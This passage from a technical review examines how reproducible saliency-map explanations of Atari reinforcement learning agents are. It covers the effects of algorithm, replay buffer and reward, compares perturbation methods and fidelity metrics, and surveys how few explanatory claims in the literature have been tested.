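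For each game, every agent receives the same 50 inputs, each a stack of four frames. Beylier and Selder collected them while ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents played. They read the positions of moving objects from the game's memory and used an input only if every named object was visible and no two overlapped.

Because the agents are all given the same inputs, differences between their profiles must come from the agents. But the frames all come from A2C play, so other agents may face situations they would seldom reach themselves. The ban on overlaps probably also removes some moments when the ball touches a brick or the paddle. Beylier and Selder repeated the Breakout analysis with new frames generated at each measurement. The DQN and QR-DQN profiles differed somewhat partway through training, but the final pattern was the same.

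### Four algorithms, four games

Beylier and Selder compared the algorithms A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. PPO trains a policy, as A2C does, but limits how far each update can change it. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The team trained ten agents with each algorithm in each of four games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man), 160 in total.

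In Breakout, all four algorithms started out similarly. The agents' attention shifted from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle before their scores noticeably improved. The algorithms later diverged, as these approximate results show.

| Algorithm | Final score | Attention on bricks | Relative change in score after recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 | 60% | close to −1 |
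| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | close to −1 |
| A2C | 400 | 20% | about 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | about 0 |

QR-DQN gave the bricks three times as much attention as A2C and PPO did, even though all three scored about the same. Weaker play could explain DQN's profile, but not this difference. If a paper reported only that its Breakout agent scored 400, readers could not tell which kind of agent it was.

The last column comes from a test of whether the attention mattered to play. Beylier and Selder changed the colour of the bricks and computed

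Δr = (score after the change − normal score) / normal score

from average scores over ten games. An agent that normally scores 400 and drops to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any algorithm. The harm therefore came from changing the bricks in particular, and only in the agents whose profiles favoured them.

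The test does not show what the DQN agents use the bricks for, such as aiming or judging how far the game has progressed. A2C and PPO agents gave the bricks about 20% of their attention but performed no worse when the colour changed, so the share of attention an agent gives to something does not directly measure how much the agent depends on it. These agents may use the bricks' position without depending on their colour.

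To test whether the algorithms differed in all four games, Beylier and Selder used a method called ANOSIM (analysis of similarities). It starts with the distance between every pair of profiles. Forty agents in a game make 780 pairs, of which 180 share an algorithm and 600 do not. ANOSIM ranks the distances from smallest to largest and computes

R = (mean rank of pairs with different algorithms − mean rank of pairs with the same algorithm) / 390

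The 390 is n(n − 1)/4 for n = 40 agents. If every same-algorithm pair were closer than every other pair, the two mean ranks would be 480.5 and 90.5, and R would be 1. If the algorithm made no difference, R would be close to 0. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. Because R depends on ranks, it measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are.

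The p-value comes from shuffling the algorithm labels and recomputing R. If b of the 99 shuffles give an R at least as high as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (99 + 1)

The lowest p-value this procedure can give is 0.01, which occurs when no shuffle matches the real value. Beylier and Selder report p = 0.01 in every game, although a figure caption gives it as below 0.01. The limit comes from the number of shuffles, not the data. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to divide forty agents into four groups of ten, and 9,999 shuffles could have brought p down to 0.0001.

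Beylier and Selder then trained five agents per algorithm and repeated the main comparisons with three other saliency methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a version of Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation method. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents favoured the bricks under every method. The exact shares of saliency varied, and SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. A saliency method's possible bias towards large objects, such as the wall of bricks, would not by itself explain why agents trained with different algorithms differ on the same frames.

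### The learning rule or its settings?

Beylier and Selder define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its hyperparameters, so these results do not isolate the effect of the rule. Their PPO agents used a discount factor of 0.98 and their A2C agents 0.99, so a point scored a hundred steps ahead was worth about 0.13 points to PPO and 0.37 to A2C. DQN and QR-DQN had different learning rates and batch sizes. Any of these settings could contribute to the differences in attention.

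Replay buffer size applies only to DQN and QR-DQN, which store past experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play and then discard it. Beylier and Selder suspected that the buffer drew the agents' attention to rare but informative events, such as particular arrangements of bricks, by keeping them available to learn from. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents in Breakout with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps, with three agents per size.

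Attention on the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. Changing this one hyperparameter shifted the attention profile almost as much as changing the algorithm. At comparable scores, DQN agents with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour, though this effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Three agents per size is a small sample, but the effect is large enough to suggest that buffer size matters. The test does not establish that rare events are the reason for the effect.

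Huber and colleagues used a DQN agent for Breakout in their benchmark but did not report its replay buffer size. A second team would have to guess this size, and could match the original score yet train an agent that relies much less on the bricks. The two agents' saliency maps would then differ even if neither team made a mistake.

An earlier paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019), used relevance propagation to track DQN agents' attention to objects in Breakout during training. According to Beylier and Selder's summary, the study linked the emergence of the agents' strategies to replay buffer size and network depth. Two teams have therefore found that the buffer matters, although in the same game and with related saliency methods. Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent and Atrey and colleagues' had different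 networks, so the link with depth is a reason to compare them cautiously.

The length of training also affects the explanation. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo et al., 2021) used perturbation saliency to study PPO agents. Beylier and Selder report that these agents' attention gradually moved closer to where human players look as their performance improved. Two checkpoints from one training run can therefore give different explanations, so a paper has to identify the checkpoint it analysed.

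### Rewards and the rules of the game

Beylier and Selder built three versions of Pong to study the effect of the reward. The first has one ball and the usual scoring. The second adds a second ball that earns nothing. In the third, the agent also gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it. The usual opponent follows only the first ball, and the balls start in opposite vertical directions, so the agent has to choose which one to meet first.

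Beylier and Selder trained 50 A2C agents on each version of the game. Agents that earned nothing from the extra ball attended mainly to the ordinary one, while agents that could earn points from both attended mainly to the extra one. The two groups were almost perfectly separated (ANOSIM R = 0.97). When the researchers swapped the balls' colours and trained another 20 agents per version, the preferences stayed the same, so colour did not explain them.

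However, the two versions differ in how the extra ball moves as well as in its reward. The ball bounces off both paddles when it is worthless but passes through the opponent's paddle when it earns points. This difference in movement could account for some of the difference in attention. Separating the effects of movement and reward would require a version that changed only the reward.

The profiles matched the agents' behaviour. In 100 controlled trials, each of 20 agents per version could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. Agents trained with the worthless ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes hit it.

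These changes to the reward show that an agent's attention can depend on what it is rewarded for. They were much larger than a choice between scaling and clipping, however, so they do not show that clipping would alter a saliency map.

Another experiment tested the effect of randomness in the task. PPO agents controlled a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. An agent could learn the movements and rely on its sense of the arm's position if the buttons were fixed, but it had to look for the buttons if they moved during training. Ten agents trained with moving buttons attended to the buttons more than ten trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009).

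Agents can't rely on memorising a movement when the buttons move, much as sticky actions discourage memorised sequences in Atari. This suggests that agents trained with and without sticky actions may attend to different things, but the evidence is indirect. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so some of the difference in what they attend to may reflect incomplete learning. A repeat with gradient saliency gave a similar but inconclusive result.

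When Beylier and Selder made the ball faster in the custom Pong game but left the paddles unchanged, A2C agents came to attend more to their own paddle than to the opponent's. A longer frame skip also lets the ball travel further between decisions, so this often unreported setting might affect attention too. Making the ball larger raised its share of attention even in untrained networks, so part of that effect came from the measurement rather than from anything the agents had learned.

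### New seeds and single frames

The ten agents for each algorithm and game differed only in their seeds. The high R values mean that their profiles were usually closer to one another than to those of agents trained with other algorithms. This supports general claims, such as the claim that DQN agents with large replay buffers rely on the bricks in Breakout. A team that retrained such an agent with the same settings could expect a similar profile.

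Many explanations in saliency papers concern particular frames, but a profile averages over 50 inputs. Suppose one agent gives the bricks 80% of its attention in half the inputs and 40% in the rest, and a second agent does the reverse. Both average 60%, but they differ by 40 percentage points on every input. The profile also treats the bricks as one object, so two agents could have identical profiles even if one attended to a tunnel on the left and the other to intact bricks on the right. We therefore can't infer from the similarity across seeds whether a bright patch at a tunnel, like the one Greydanus and colleagues described, would reappear in a retrained agent.

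Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten seeds each and otherwise identical settings, then compared the words that mattered most to each version's decision on the same text. On average, 40% to 60% of these words differed between seeds. In one example, two versions gave the same correct answer with high confidence but attended to entirely different words. They found similar patterns with attention weights, gradients and LIME.

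One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, would work for Atari maps as well:

J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of items that two versions rank highest. If each set has ten items and they share six, the union has 14, and J = 1 − 6/14, or about 57%.

The figures for text may not carry over to Atari. Seeds could matter more for agents, because agents generate their own training data. They could also matter less, because an Atari screen has only a few moving objects and two competent agents may have to follow mostly the same ones. Beylier and Selder's design could be used to test this directly, since it has several agents per algorithm and a common set of inputs. The extra step would be to compare the agents' maps on each input before averaging.

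*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) also found results that depend on the seed, though it studied language models trained by reinforcement learning and does not concern saliency maps. Nautiyal rewarded a small model for producing a nonsense word and tested whether attribution methods could identify the kind of responses that had taught it to do so. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on three seeds. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the model from the second seed, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than chance.

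In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to join a conversation. When they repeated one training objective with three seeds, the results varied more than they had between different objectives. They conclude that researchers comparing objectives should count training runs, not test examples, as their observations. By that rule, a saliency study of 2,000 frames from one agent would have only one observation about the agent's training recipe.

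## How much does the map depend on the saliency method and its settings?

Two teams can get different saliency maps for the same agent and frame because each must choose how to alter the frame and which output to measure. The most detailed evidence comes from Huber and colleagues, who applied five perturbation methods to four fixed DQN agents. On their Ms. Pac-Man agent, maps made by covering pixels in black scored almost six times as high as random maps in one version of a fidelity test, but lower than random maps in another. Maps made by covering pixels in grey scored lower than random maps in the first version and higher in the second.

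### How the methods score a pixel

In the formulas below, I is the original input, I′ is an altered copy, and q(I) is the value the agent assigns to the action being explained, usually the action it would choose.

Occlusion slides a small square patch of one colour across the frame. Each pixel λ under the patch receives the score

S(λ) = 1 − q(I′)

Huber and colleagues took this formula from a software library, tf-explain, because the original description of occlusion gives few details. The formula differs from the drop in value, q(I) − q(I′), only by a constant that disappears when the map is rescaled, so it can be used for Q-values even though they can be far above 1. The score keeps its sign, so pixels rank highest if hiding them lowers the value and lowest if hiding them raises it, as hiding a dangerous ghost might.

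RISE fills a coarse grid with ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 with probability p, enlarges the grid into a smooth mask M, and multiplies the frame by it, so that the zeros turn parts of the frame black. After N random masks, the score is

S(λ) = (1 / pN) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel scores highly if the network's value tended to be high when that pixel was visible. Because the masks are random, an exact rerun needs their seed.

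Reproducing a map also requires the right meaning of p. In the formula, p is the probability that a cell stays visible, but in their list of tested settings Huber and colleagues call it the probability that a pixel is occluded. The two definitions give the same result at p = 0.5, the value they used in the end. At p = 0.8, the value in their best-scoring combination, a reader following the formula would hide about 20% of the frame, while a reader following the list would hide about 80%.

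LIME first divides the frame into segments of similar pixels. It blacks out random combinations of segments, records the network's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. With linear regression, this means choosing the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ κᵢ [q(Iᵢ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ]²

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible in sample i and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ weights samples close to the original frame more heavily. Every pixel in segment j gets the score wⱼ. The segments come from a separate image-processing algorithm that does not use the agent. Huber and colleagues tried three such algorithms: SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb.

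SARFA tries to isolate what matters to one action, â. It has no perturbation of its own and can use a blur or a black patch. Puri and colleagues begin by converting the Q-values into shares with a softmax:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

They measure how far the share of the chosen action falls when the state s becomes the altered state s′, which gives Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). Then they leave out â and compute the softmax over the other actions, P_rem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, shows how strongly the perturbation has rearranged those actions:

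D = KL(P_rem(s′) ‖ P_rem(s)) = Σₐ P_rem(s′, a) ln [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares, and approaches 0 as those shares change. S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low whenever either is low. *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, a web page by Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), illustrates the purpose of K with a chess position. Removing a black pawn makes one bishop move look relatively worse, but only because another bishop move has become better. The pawn is therefore irrelevant to the original move, and K should reduce its score.

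A perturbation can also make the chosen action more attractive, which makes Δp negative. Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, so a program needs an extra rule for these regions, such as setting their saliency to zero.

The softmax makes SARFA sensitive to the scale of the reward as well. With Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the best action gets 63% of the softmax probability. If every reward were ten times as large, the Q-values would be 20, 10 and 5, and the best action would get more than 99.99%. The agent's preferences would be the same, but a perturbation would have to be much stronger to change Δp.

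### One term in four versions

Other papers print different formulas for K. Huber and colleagues give one in the appendix of their 2021 preprint and another in the 2022 journal version. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a further variant.

| Source | K as printed |
|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 1 / (1 + KL(altered ‖ original)) |
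| Huber and colleagues, preprint | KL(altered ‖ original) |
| Huber and colleagues, journal version | 1 / (1 + KL(original ‖ altered)) |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 / (1 + KL(original)), with no second distribution |

Chen and colleagues' version is impossible to compute as printed, because a divergence compares two distributions. The preprint's version is a bigger problem because it runs without error but gives the wrong map.

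For example, an agent might have Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Covering region A lowers only the first value, to 0.8, so region A matters specifically to the chosen action. Covering region B raises only the third value, to 2.0, like the pawn in the chess example. For region A, Δp is 0.29 and D is 0. For region B, Δp is 0.21 and D is 0.26. Puri and colleagues' formula gives A a score of 0.45 and B a score of 0.33. With the preprint's formula, A scores 0 and B scores 0.23, so the ranking reverses and region A, which SARFA should highlight, disappears from the map. Swapping the two distributions, as in the journal version, hardly matters here, and B still scores 0.33.

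The SARFA results are the same in the preprint and the journal version, so at most one of the two formulas describes the program that produced them. The program probably used something close to Puri and colleagues' definition, because SARFA did well at finding what affects the choice of action, and the preprint's formula should do badly at that. A reader can be certain only by checking the code, which both teams link to.

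### Sanity checks

A formula can be correct and still produce maps that have little to do with what the agent learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2018, for image classifiers. As Huber and colleagues summarise their findings, some gradient methods gave maps that depended only weakly on the network's learned weights. Huber and colleagues applied the test to perturbation maps of agents:

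1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original one. High similarity is a bad sign.

They compared maps for 1,000 states per game using three similarity measures: the rank correlation of the pixels, a structural similarity index (SSIM), and the correlation between histograms of edge directions (HOG). A map can come out as the negative of the original, so they also compared each new map after multiplying it by −1 and kept the higher similarity. As a baseline, pairs of random maps had average similarities below 0.04 on all three measures.

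Most of the methods passed. LIME had a high HOG similarity even on random networks, probably because the edges of its segments stay in the same place whatever the agent has learned. LIME scored low on the other two measures.

Greydanus and colleagues' method was the main exception. Randomising the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into action values, changed its maps little. Huber and colleagues suspected that either the blur or the score was the cause, so they varied each separately. The score sums the squared changes of all the outputs. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

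Huber and colleagues think that the original score responds to a general disturbance of the outputs. The algebra of a linear output layer supports this. If a perturbation changes the last hidden layer by Δh and the output weights are W, the outputs change by WΔh and the score is ½‖WΔh‖². For random W, this is on average proportional to ‖Δh‖², so a region tends to be bright under almost any output weights if perturbing it strongly changes the hidden layer. A single action's value changes by w·Δh, whose sign depends on the weights, so new weights rearrange a map based on that change.

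The result may not hold for Greydanus and colleagues' maps, because their A3C agents had policy outputs, whereas the DQN agents in the benchmark output Q-values, which all tend to rise and fall together with the value of the state. Running the same test on the released A3C checkpoints would show whether it does. Even a map that passes, by depending on every layer, can still highlight the wrong pixels.

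### The insertion metric

To measure whether the highlighted pixels are the right ones, Huber and colleagues computed the insertion metric in these steps:

1. Start with a frame that is entirely black or entirely random noise.
2. Reveal the 84 pixels that the saliency map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the frame.
3. Run the network and record its output for the action being explained.
4. Reveal the next 84 pixels, and repeat until the whole frame is visible.
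5. Plot the outputs and compute the area under the curve.

A good map should make the output recover early, which gives a large area. Suppose an agent values the full frame at 10 and the black frame at 2, and that we reveal the pixels in four steps instead of 84. If we divide each output by 10, three maps might give the following curves.

| Share of pixels visible | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
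| 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.25 |

Map A beats map B because it ranks the important pixels first. Map C wins because it reveals the pellets early and the ghosts last, so for most of the curve the agent sees a frame that looks better than the real one. Occlusion would tend to produce curves like this, since its signed scores rank pixels that make the frame look better to the agent first and pixels that make it look worse last.

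This probably contributes to the high scores in the benchmark. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as in the example, an area of 3.08 means that the agent assigned the partly revealed frames, on average, about three times the value of the complete one. Low-value states add to the effect. Some Ms. Pac-Man states had Q-values near 1 and others near 50, so after division, the same 10-point overestimate counts about fifty times as much in a state near 1.

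Huber and colleagues tested other ways of normalising the curve and chose the one with the smallest standard deviation across states. Forcing every curve to run from 0 to 1 gave the largest standard deviations, up to 165, because the agents sometimes assigned a higher value to the black or noisy frame than to the real one, which turns the curve upside down. However, a smaller standard deviation does not necessarily mean a more reliable metric, since dividing Q-values of up to 50 by numbers of similar size reduces their spread in any case.

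### Value of the state, value of the action

A Q-value is the sum of the state value and the action's advantage, and Huber and colleagues measured the two separately. For the value of the state they used q(I, a) itself, divided by its value on the original frame. For the advantage, which they call the action value, they subtracted the average over all the actions:

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (1/|𝒜|) Σ_b q(I, b)

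where |𝒜| is the number of actions.

Suppose that covering the score display lowers every Q-value by 3. Occlusion would give the display a saliency of 3, making it one of the brightest areas on the map. SARFA would give it 0, because subtracting the same number from every Q-value leaves the softmax unchanged. Both results are right, because the display affects the agent's estimate of how well the game is going but not its choice of action. In the benchmark, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected for Ms. Pac-Man highlighted the score, while maps from all the other methods frequently did.

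This explains why occlusion did best on state value and SARFA on action value. Wang and colleagues measured a tiny gap between the values of the best two actions in Seaquest, which suggests that a raw Q-value can easily depend far more on the state than on the action. A paper that uses occlusion on raw Q-values to explain "the agent's decision" may mostly be explaining the agent's estimate of future reward.

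### Black, grey and noise

The table below gives averages over 1,000 states of Ms. Pac-Man. Each column heading gives the output measured and the kind of frame the insertion metric starts from.

| Saliency map | State value, black | State value, noise | Action value, black | Action value, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
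| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

A map's score depends on the frame the metric starts from. When the metric starts from a black frame, black occlusion scores 3.08 on state value, against 0.53 for a random map. When it starts from noise, the same maps of the same agent score 0.54, below the random map's 0.85. Grey occlusion scores 2.98 with a noise start and 0.32 with a black start. SARFA's results on action value also depend on the starting frame, with the black version scoring highest from a black frame and the blurred version from noise.

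Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Black occlusion's score of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2, so the standard error would be about 0.1 if the 1,000 states were independent. They come from a stream of play and are not fully independent, but the same reversal appears in Frostbite. On black, black occlusion scores 5.65 there and a random map scores 0.51. On noise, black occlusion scores 0.56, a random map 0.88 and grey occlusion 3.54.

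Most Atari games have a black background, so a black patch deletes an object, while a grey patch adds a grey one. If the patch covers a ghost, the saliency map shows what the agent would do without the ghost when the patch is black, and with a grey square over the ghost when it is grey. Grey patches probably give similar maps to noise because the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages to mid-grey, so a network whose filters combine neighbouring pixels may respond to both in a similar way. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur to avoid this dependence on colour, but blurring also turned out to favour one starting frame.

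RISE came closest to working everywhere, but it scored much lower than the best method in each column. Breakout was an exception to the pattern, with LIME doing best on most measures. One LIME variant averaged 7.48 there on state value from black, though the standard deviation was 9.6.

Some of the smaller differences mean little. In Space Invaders, random maps scored 0.89 on action value from noise and beat all the methods in the main experiment. Grey occlusion later scored 1.04. With standard deviations of 4.2 and 3.5, the standard error of this 0.15 difference would be about 0.17 if the two sets of scores were independent. There is therefore no good reason in the table to prefer grey occlusion to a random map.

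Huber and colleagues conclude that no method identifies the most relevant region in general. Each can be used to answer a narrower question. For example, SARFA with black patches shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action in Ms. Pac-Man. Later summaries can omit such conditions. Saulières describes what appears to be this insertion test and reports that SARFA is one of the two best approaches. That result holds for action value with black patches and a black starting frame, but not for SARFA in general.

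### How the benchmark chose its settings

The scores above already come from a careful search over settings. Huber and colleagues judged each of their 4,918 combinations of settings by the insertion metric, adding the standardised results for state value and action value and averaging over the black and noise versions of the metric. They ran each combination on ten states because using 1,000 would have taken too long.

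They picked those ten states from 22 candidate sets. For each set, they ranked 28 variants of occlusion by score and compared the ranking with the one from all 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man states. The best set had a rank correlation of 0.96 for action value and 0.95 for state value. These correlations are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 22 sets. They also cover only occlusion, so it is unknown whether the ten states were equally suitable for tuning LIME or RISE.

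Small changes in patch size or radius had large effects on the combined score. For occlusion with black patches, the score was 6.76 with patches of one pixel, 2.33 with two-by-two patches and 0.32 with three-by-three. For Greydanus and colleagues' method, it fell from 0.94 at a radius of three pixels to −0.84 at five and −3.94 at seven, then rose to 0.68 at nine. This irregular pattern may be partly noise, since it comes from only ten states.

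To keep the benchmark's final experiment manageable, Huber and colleagues used the best combination of settings that took at most three seconds per map on their graphics card, not the best they found overall. This limit excluded occlusion with one-pixel patches, which took 10.94 seconds, while SARFA's chosen setting was right at the limit, at 3.00 seconds. A team that followed the same rule on a faster card would choose different settings and get different maps from the same agents.

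The results also call for caution because the benchmark has only one agent per game, so it cannot separate the properties of a game from those of a single training run. Huber and colleagues also tuned the methods on the same metric they later used to judge them, apparently using states from only one of the four games. This is a reasonable way to give each method a fair chance, but the scores then show how well a method can do on this metric. A method tuned by eye could do much worse.

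In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues showed that metrics of this kind can be unreliable for image classifiers and that their results depend on details such as how the pixels are altered. They recommended using several versions of a metric and investigating why their results differ. Huber and colleagues followed this advice, and the reversal they found between black and noise is the same problem in agents. No such metric is neutral, because it has to hide pixels somehow and will give higher scores to maps from methods that hide them in a similar way.

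### Do other comparisons agree?

Comparisons that use other measures also favour particular methods under particular conditions. Chen and colleagues tested whether a saliency map contains enough information to predict the agent's move. For each feature of the screen, they found the action to which it contributed most. They then took a vote among the features near the agent and compared the winning action with the agent's choice. Across five methods tested on DQN agents, perturbation methods predicted actions better than gradient methods. But the vote requires a definition of "near" for every game. In Breakout, for example, it was the number of bricks between a brick and the paddle. Chen and colleagues chose these definitions by intuition.

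The deletion metric is the reverse of insertion, removing the most salient pixels first. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* uses deletion to compare gradient and perturbation methods on a DQN agent in Breakout. Huber and colleagues avoided it because it resembles the way perturbation methods make their maps, which could give those methods an advantage over gradient methods.

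People's performance with a map is weaker evidence of its fidelity, since a map can help someone without matching what the network depends on. In a study by Puri and colleagues, forty players solved 72% of chess puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, and 25% with maps from Iyer and colleagues' method. Puri and colleagues describe Iyer and colleagues' maps in the text as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures. They also implemented that method themselves, so its poor result may be partly due to their implementation.

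Explanation methods often disagree outside reinforcement learning too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a prediction among its input features. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to choices that papers often leave unstated, including what counts as the absence of a feature and what reference the method compares the input with. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct until these choices are specified.

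Black and grey patches fit this account well, since they are two definitions of absence. Comparing agents avoids part of the problem if every map uses the same method and settings, and therefore the same definition of absence. The result may still hold only for that definition.

### What a second team needs to recompute a map

Besides the checkpoint and the frames, a second team needs to know which output the map explains (a raw Q-value, a softmax share, an advantage or a state value) and for which action. It needs the scoring formula, including how it treats negative scores, and the rules for enlarging and rescaling the map. It also needs to know what colour or blur replaces the pixels, expressed on the numerical scale of the network's input, and whether the perturbation affects all the stacked frames or only the latest.

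Each saliency method adds its own settings. The table lists the settings that Huber and colleagues' selection rule picks out, along with details that a reader would still have to find in their code.

| Method | Settings in the paper | Settings left to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Two-by-two black patches, raw Q-value | Distance between patches |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | Blurred circles of radius 3, one every third pixel | Width of the blur |
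| SARFA | Black circles of radius 2 | Treatment of negative Δp; form of K |
| RISE | 1,000 masks from 8 × 8 grids, p = 0.5, raw Q-value | Seed for the masks |
| LIME with SLIC | 200 segments, compactness 10, smoothing 0.25, 2,000 samples | Weighting of samples; seed |

Even this unusually well-documented benchmark leaves some details of every method to be found in the code. A paper should also report which settings its authors tried, on which frames, and by what criterion they chose among them. Huber and colleagues warn that adjusting settings until the maps look reasonable can produce convincing maps that do not match what the agent depends on. If the paper gives only the final settings, a second team can recompute such a map exactly without seeing any sign of the problem.

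## How many explanatory claims have been tested, and what did the tests show?

Recomputing a saliency map does not test the claim drawn from it. Atrey and colleagues found that only 3 of 46 claims in the literature up to 2019 were backed by an experiment. They then tested three claims about agents they had trained themselves, and concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot establish them. Later experiments on modified Atari games support this caution. However, some statistics in Atrey and colleagues' paper conflict with its text, and a claim may fail a test because the agent learned something narrower than people assumed rather than because its map was wrong.

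### The survey

Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers that cited the work introducing one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of these papers used the maps as evidence for claims about an agent, making 46 such claims in total.

| Kind of map | Claims backed by an experiment | Claims offering an explanation | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Perturbation | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Attention | 0 | 8 | 9 |
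| Jacobian | 0 | 19 | 21 |
| All four kinds | 3 | 40 | 46 |

All 46 claims treat a bright region as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain what the agent has learned or why it acts as it does. Three of the 46 (about 7%) come with an experiment. Sorting the claims took some judgement. For example, the six counted as offering no explanation include Greydanus and colleagues' statement that their Breakout agent enters a "tunneling mode".

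The 7% figure gives most weight to the papers that make the most claims. Of the 46 claims listed in the appendix, 17 come from one paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018), and some of these describe successive moments in what appears to be one game of Ms. Pac-Man. Greydanus and colleagues made eight claims, Mott and colleagues six, and Nikulin and colleagues four. The remaining seven papers made 11 in total.

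All three tested claims come from two papers, which tested every claim the survey took from them. Without Yang and colleagues' paper, the share of tested claims rises to 3 in 29, or 10%. Counted by paper, it is 2 in 11, or 18%. Most papers tested none of their claims, but 7% is the share of claims tested, not the chance that a typical paper tests its claims. Eleven papers are too few to estimate that chance well. Even if they were a random sample, 2 in 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

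Two of the three tests modified the game. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, their agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared a triangular group of ships. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same strategy and failed.

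The other test was weaker because it did not involve changing the game. In *Visualizing and Discovering Behavioural Weaknesses in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal inferred that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They then watched it play several games and saw that it mostly died of suffocation, which was new evidence about its behaviour. If only tests that change the game are counted, the count falls to 2 in 46, both from one paper.

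All three tested claims describe a weakness in the agent, and the tests supported all three. The survey's more favorable claims, such as that an agent had learned a sophisticated aiming strategy, were not tested.

### Claims that a test could contradict

Some of the untested claims are precise enough to test. Mott and colleagues describe invisible trip-wires on either side of the ship in Space Invaders, and write that "if a bullet crosses one of them the agent immediately evades them". An experimenter could place bullets just inside and just outside a trip-wire and record how often the ship moves. If it moved equally often in both cases, the claim would be false.

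Yang and colleagues write that an Enduro agent close to its target "celebrates in advance". They base this on saliency moving from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remained. An experimenter could test whether the number on the counter causes that shift, but no result would show whether the agent was celebrating.

In symbols, the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend for claims is

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, resulting in B

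X stands for concepts on the screen, R for something the network computes from the pixels, and B for behaviour over many frames. Only X and B can be observed directly. The form therefore makes explicit two inferences that a phrase like "the agent aims at tunnels" leaves implicit. The first is from the bright region to what the network has learned, and the second is from what the network has learned to what the agent does.

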